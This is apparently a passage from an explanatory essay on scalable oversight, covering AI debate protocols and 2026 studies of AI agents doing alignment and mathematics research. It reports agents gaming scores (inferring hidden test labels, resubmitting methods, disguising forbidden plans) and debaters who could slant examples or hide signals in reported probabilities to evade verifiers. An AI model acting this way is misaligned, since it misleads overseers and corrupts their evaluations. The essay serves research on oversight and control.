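| Form of the argument at each level | False subclaims that can overturn it | Chance that one random pick is false | Repetitions for five levels |
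|---|---|---|---|
| A majority of 99, with 66 said to be true | 17 | 26% | about 900 |
| A majority of 99, with 50 said to be true | 1 | 2% | about 310 million |
| All 99 must be true | 1 | 1% | about 9.5 billion |

Bob needs to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't need to know which parts are false. Honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. In prover-estimator debate, the guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and Bob may need a different strategy for each dishonest Alice. Li and colleagues expect the stronger guarantee to make training more stable.

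They also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if Bob and the judge can learn about human judgements only by asking for them. For an argument in which every step must hold, the last row of the table is close to the best possible, because it amounts to checking everything. To escape this limit, someone would have to "read the code" behind human judgement, which Li and colleagues think implausible, or find other information for the checker to use. They leave open the possibility that Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice could help him.

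This limit affects alignment more than many other fields. The evidence that a drug works may resemble the first row, whereas the claim that a model is safe in every situation has the form of the last row.

### Honest debaters who mislead

A debate can reach the right verdict and still leave the judge with a false impression. Suppose Alice correctly argues that a test for deception is valid. From dozens of sound examples, she picks only those in which a rival training method did badly. Her statements and conclusion are all true, but the research team judging the debate forms a poor opinion of the rival method, which nobody asked her to assess.

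*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, September 2026) argues that guarantees about verdicts still let debaters choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. An AI system could use these choices to pursue its own aim without ever losing a debate because of it.

Holland and colleagues work out one case mathematically, using the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice reports how likely raters are to give a certain answer. The verifier has to tolerate small errors in these reports. At K = 1, the least demanding case in the earlier example, it accepts a figure within about 0.17 percentage points of what raters turn out to say. If the true figure is 75 per cent, Alice can report 75.1 to signal one thing and 74.9 to signal another, and the verifier will accept either. She can convey almost no information this way in a single report,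 but they show that the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

This result measures how much hidden information a transcript could carry, not whether people would notice it or be swayed by it. A person is unlikely to spot a pattern in the third digit of a thousand probabilities, though another AI system reading the transcript might. Slanted examples seem a more immediate danger for human judges, and the calculation doesn't directly cover them. Holland and colleagues suggest having the opponent look for small errors that persist over many rounds. This makes the hints harder to hide, but it requires more work from the verifier and addresses only this one strategy.

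For a yes-or-no question, people could ignore the transcript and read only the verdict. That is harder in research, where they use the reasoning to decide what to study next.

### Judges who share a mistake

A theorem that relativises holds for every oracle, including one that gives wrong answers. So if the oracle is human judgement and people misjudge a step, even a perfect protocol will reach the conclusion that their misjudgement implies.

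Asking more people helps only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each rater has a 60 per cent chance of judging a step correctly, independently of the others. A majority of 101 raters will then be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if the step plays on a common misconception and each rater has a 60 per cent chance of getting it wrong, the majority will be wrong equally often, and repeating the question makes people more confident in the mistake. The Alignment Project notes that human biases are highly correlated across time and between judges, which undermines Chen and colleagues' suggestion that majority answers could make a task robust.

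In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple forms of oversight had seemed to succeed. They found that the human evaluators had probably done well partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve, while the evaluators' biases remain.

One way to allow for shared mistakes is to assume that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, without assuming anything about which ones. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes letting Bob overrule the human judge on that fraction of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can then win only with an argument that holds up whichever answers are wrong, as long as the fraction of wrong answers is at most ε. Bob must decide in advance which answers he would reject. In practice, developers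 might freeze a copy of him and ask it about each question, resetting it each time, much as Guan and colleagues rewind their prover.

The difficulty is deciding which questions the fraction refers to. People may be wrong on only 1 per cent of the questions they normally meet, but debaters trained to win may learn to steer every debate towards unusual questions that people mostly get wrong. UK AISI expects research agents trained on reviewers' verdicts to do much the same. Developers can see which questions trained debaters ask and could measure people's errors on those instead, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

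A reader of the proposal doubted that anyone could measure ε, because many of the questions have no known right answer. The same reader worried that Bob's new right might let him defeat Alice even when she is right, because the answers relevant to any one claim are such a tiny share of all possible questions that he might be able to overrule every one of them. A reply to the first point suggested comparing ordinary judgements with those of larger, more expert teams who had more time, which would help where extra effort makes people more accurate. Failing that, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its research, then lower it slightly. But a value chosen that way could easily be smaller than people's real error rate on the questions that decide the debate.

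## How well checking has worked on real AI research

Nobody knows how often people would misjudge the questions that decide a debate about alignment. But in 2026, several groups gave AI systems real research problems and recorded what happened when programs or experts checked the results.

### Wei's "verifier's law"

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily someone can verify the result. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. His reason is that in reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training strengthens whatever produced the high scores. Anyone who can score a task automatically can therefore train a model on it.

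Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked instead of only passing or failing. Finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one is a problem with all five. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions and keeps the ones that score best, has worked on problems of this kind.

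People can also make a task easier to check by preparing for it. Reading a stranger's code is tedious, but once someone has written good tests, a computer can check any number of programs. Other tasks are harder to prepare for in this way. Wei points out that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few words, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Checking the claim that a training method will keep future models honest is more like checking the diet.

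Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The solved benchmarks therefore include very few tasks that are hard to check, and they can't show how much worse AI does on such tasks. A better test would give the same model both easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks, and two studies from the summer of 2026 come close to doing that.

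### Ten failures that a program can score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked whether AI agents could find training methods that make models behave better. They chose ten failures, partly because public benchmarks already measured them. They include deception, which here means that a model under pressure says something it knows to be false, and sycophancy, which means that a model gives way to a user's mistaken belief.

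Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, write a short paper describing a method, train a small open model for about 30 minutes and send the model to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read each other's results and build on them.

For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had covered:

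gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that improved from 60 to 90 per cent would close three-quarters of the gap to 100 per cent. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results. With three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the product of the three results, so a method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two and none of it on the third would score zero. Methods that noticeably damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions didn't count.

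Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. On all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and to nearly all the tests with Petri, a tool for automated audits like those Leike describes.

These extra tests make it unlikely that the agents had just learned the quirks of the benchmarks they optimised. The choice of benchmarks still mattered a great deal. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

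Even a large improvement can leave many failures. On average, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap for deception. If a model lied in 40 per cent of a benchmark's situations, an improvement of that size would reduce the rate to 6 per cent. Developers would welcome that, but they still couldn't call the model honest.

The table compares the hexagon problem with two tasks from alignment, using Wei's five properties.

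| Property | Packing hexagons | Scoring a model on a deception benchmark | Judging whether a method will keep a much stronger model honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what is good | Yes | Yes, once people accept the benchmark | Limited |
| Fast to check | Yes | Fairly, after 30 minutes of training | No |
| Many checks at once | Yes | Yes | No, because experts have to weigh the evidence |
| Score tracks quality | Yes | Only as well as the benchmark tracks honesty | Nobody has a score to compare |
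| Solutions can be ranked | Yes | Yes | Only roughly |

The agents worked on the task in the middle column, but people who want to rely on their methods have to do the task in the right column.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

For seven of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

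Anthropic's chart for deception shows the agents closing 85 per cent of the gap and human researchers closing 20 per cent. The human figure averages six people's ideas, whereas the agents' figure averages the final results of several runs, each of which kept the best of many attempts. Anthropic also writes that Claude's best method performed 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, a much smaller lead than the chart suggests.

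The researchers also had no chance to see a score and try again, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the winner is. If all the methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 150 would score about 8 points too high on average. The best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, would score about 3 points too high. Chen and colleagues mention both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They read it as support for having people build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

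Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference to the final scores. On these problems, the agents apparently didn't need an expert to suggest a starting point. But people had already decided which failures mattered, how to measure them and which shortcuts to forbid.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it found a set of about 2,400 training examples that closed 65 per cent of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. This is closer to Leike's plan, in which one generation of models helps to align the next. It is also a weaker test than the main experiment, because Sonnet 5 was trying to raise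 the Petri score itself. The agents in the main experiment never optimised for Petri, so a good Petri result was independent evidence.

### Agents that gamed the score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, shows what can go wrong when agents optimise a number. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weak model's labels. Their score was the share of the performance gap they recovered, a measure introduced by Burns and colleagues. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 per cent in five days, for about $18,000.

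Some of the agents' other high scores had nothing to do with learning from a weak supervisor:

- On mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right.
- On programming problems, agents ran the candidate programs to see which ones worked, and so didn't need the weak model's labels at all.
- An agent worked out hidden test labels by submitting the same predictions twice with one answer changed. Whichever version scored higher had the right answer.

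None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Wen and colleagues used the programming and mathematics problems only to see whether ideas from a third dataset carried over. The best idea worked on both, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming.

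Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they applied the idea badly, since they tried only one way of getting preferences out of the model. Until someone gets it to work, the 97 per cent remains a result about small models and one dataset.

Part of the study directly supports Leike, who is one of its authors. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took them far less time than coming up with those solutions would have. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results, because the agents may then produce methods that work for reasons nobody can understand.

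Chen and colleagues took more precautions. A monitor, also running Opus 4.8, read each method's code before the agent could run it, and another checked that the code matched the written description. A later search through the records of all 1,601 methods found cheating in 39, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others had imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 was among the methods that the study reported.

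The 2.4 per cent includes only the cheating that the monitor noticed, and the monitor was the same model as the agents. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's plans to cheat still tend to appear in its written reasoning. That may not be true of later models.

Automatic checks can also be wrong without anyone trying to cheat. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems scored by automatic tests. It examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full set. OpenAI had picked the problems most likely to reveal faulty tests, so the 59.4 per cent rate can't be applied to the other 362. In June, the research group Epoch AI corrected errors affecting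 42 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of difficult mathematics. These tasks have much clearer right answers than alignment does, and people had spent years building and using tests like these.

### Open-ended research that experts graded

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the score. They gave agents running Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for experiments to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for the conference.

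One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was how language models' personas are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The agents had no access to the human answers.

They did all the engineering without help, reviewing the literature, repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. But the first paper scored 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the second scored 1, a "strong reject".

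According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents began with sensible ideas that resembled the experts' early approaches, but abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals inside the model and, when they didn't work, concluded that none would. Viet Nguyen, who graded the agent's paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

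Chen's main experiments also used Opus 4.8, so a difference between models doesn't explain why one set of results was so much better. The gap fits Wei's law, but the studies differed in other ways too. Chen's agents could test an idea in half an hour and only had to raise a score. Nobody assessed whether their short papers would have been accepted at NeurIPS. Kirgis's agents had to produce a single paper that met the standard of a leading conference, and their only feedback was written criticism.

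The evidence is also thin. Kirgis and colleagues graded only two papers. The graders knew that an AI system had written both, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The team saw most of the same failures when it repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, but it hadn't tested Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited that model's abilities in AI research. Several of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design. The team published most of the material so that others could check its interpretation.

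It matters for Leike's argument that the graders had spent months on exactly the question they were judging, because they had in effect already done the work of generation. Kirgis and colleagues say that grading of this depth takes days, much longer than the 12 hours of reviewing that Leike allowed for a NeurIPS paper. The graders' verdicts show that people can recognise poor research on a problem they have nearly solved, but an automated alignment researcher would be most useful on problems that nobody has solved.

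### What the AI reviewers caught

Leike cites a 2022 experiment in which people found about 50 per cent more flaws when they had model-written critiques. Kirgis's study is a newer and harder case, because its agents could send their drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and a review form.

Over fifteen rounds of revision, this internal reviewer never accepted a draft. It also found many of the faults that the experts later found. The expert on personas complained that the study's five main traits seemed hand-picked, and the AI review had already called them hand-picked and "the friendliest possible case". On the other paper, the AI review noted that six failed statistics couldn't show that nothing would work, which was close to Nguyen's main objection.

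The reviews were less useful for deciding what to do next. They listed serious faults alongside many small ones, and the agents treated all of these as equally important. The agents mostly qualified their claims instead of designing a better experiment. One outside AI reviewer was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its opinion in their final reports.

Kirgis and colleagues see signs here that models may be better at judging research than at doing it. But they can't tell how accurate the internal reviewer was, because both papers were bad and a program that always printed "reject" would have had the same record. Researchers would have to include good papers and see whether the reviewer accepted them. The reviewer was also too generous, since it mostly returned "weak reject" for papers the experts thought were far below the standard.

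The study includes another small test of AI checking. In five cases, an assistant agent invented or misrepresented a result, and the agent in charge, which had been told to double-check, caught it each time. This is encouraging, but the errors were honest ones, so the cases don't show what would happen if the agent in charge had an incentive to let a false result stand.

### Mathematics, where a proof can be checked

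Mathematics should be the easiest research to check, because Lean can verify a formal proof. OpenAI has claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, the model took 88 hours to develop the solution, and formalising and verifying it took 17 hours. By these figures, generation took about five times as long as verification, even though the 17 hours included translating the proof into a form that a computer could check.

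On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems or groups of results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42 per cent of the main results came with Lean proofs. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the rest might contain errors.

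Some of OpenAI's manuscripts contained errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes how one wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three the day after release. Mint reports that it also revised 14 others to correct problems with proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the total, but that figure counts only those with problems that had been found and reported early on. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be right or repairable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the proofs without a Lean version.

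The three withdrawals are also a small, real example of the correlated errors that worry UK AISI. One mistake led to all three withdrawals, so a reader who had counted the papers as separate successes would have been wrong about each of them. A shared assumption about how models behave is much harder to trace than a dependence between mathematical papers, which someone can find by following the citations and the logic.

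Many of the manuscripts were also hard for people to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), an academic says that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. If he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and it called at least one of the best-known results "a serious hallucination". Somebody would still have to check that criticism to know whether the proof was wrong. Other mathematicians were more positive. Infobae quotes one who thought the papers he had looked at cited earlier work better than usual, and another who thought the release had opened a new era.

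A Lean proof doesn't have to be readable, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches its title. OpenAI had taken more care with a smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in which it said that it had helped to formalise the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) had conceded that its attempts at ten research-level problems were hard to verify without expert review.

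So the same company produced results faster than people could check them, even in the field with the best checking tools. The backlog may shrink as models get better at writing Lean proofs. Alignment researchers can't expect the same help, because nobody knows how to state most of their claims in a form that could be proved.

Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell how often the model produces convincing but wrong arguments. Anyone deciding how far to trust an automated alignment researcher would want to know how often it does the same.

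### From a better score to a judgement about a model

In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues at UK AISI examine, people still make the most important judgements during the early stages of automation. They decide whether results will hold outside the experiment, whether a model is exploiting the measure, and whether the tests cover enough situations. The study of ten failures followed this pattern, with agents finding methods that raised the scores and people left to decide what the scores meant.

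Chen and colleagues acknowledge three limits to their work. They tested capabilities in only three areas, so a method could have damaged others. They didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which most advanced models go through. And their agents can't work on a failure that has no benchmark, either because the failure is new or because it was too rare in weaker models to measure.

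One proposal is to train a model to forecast how new AI models will misbehave. It would learn from past generations, using only what developers knew about one model to predict the failures of the next. People could score these predictions because the later model's behaviour is already known, whereas they normally can't check such a judgement when they need it. The method would work less well for kinds of failure that no earlier generation had or that people never noticed.

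Speed is another difficulty. Five agents can easily test about 150 methods in two days if each method needs half an hour of training. If a failure appeared only after a model had worked on its own for three days, 150 tests would take them 90 days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

None of this research tested reviewers against an agent that was determined to mislead them. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and their agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. They recommend borrowing from AI control, where researchers instruct a model to act as a saboteur and measure how well a monitor catches it. The researchers know what the model sabotaged, so they can count what the monitor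 misses. However, a real saboteur might use a method they hadn't thought of.
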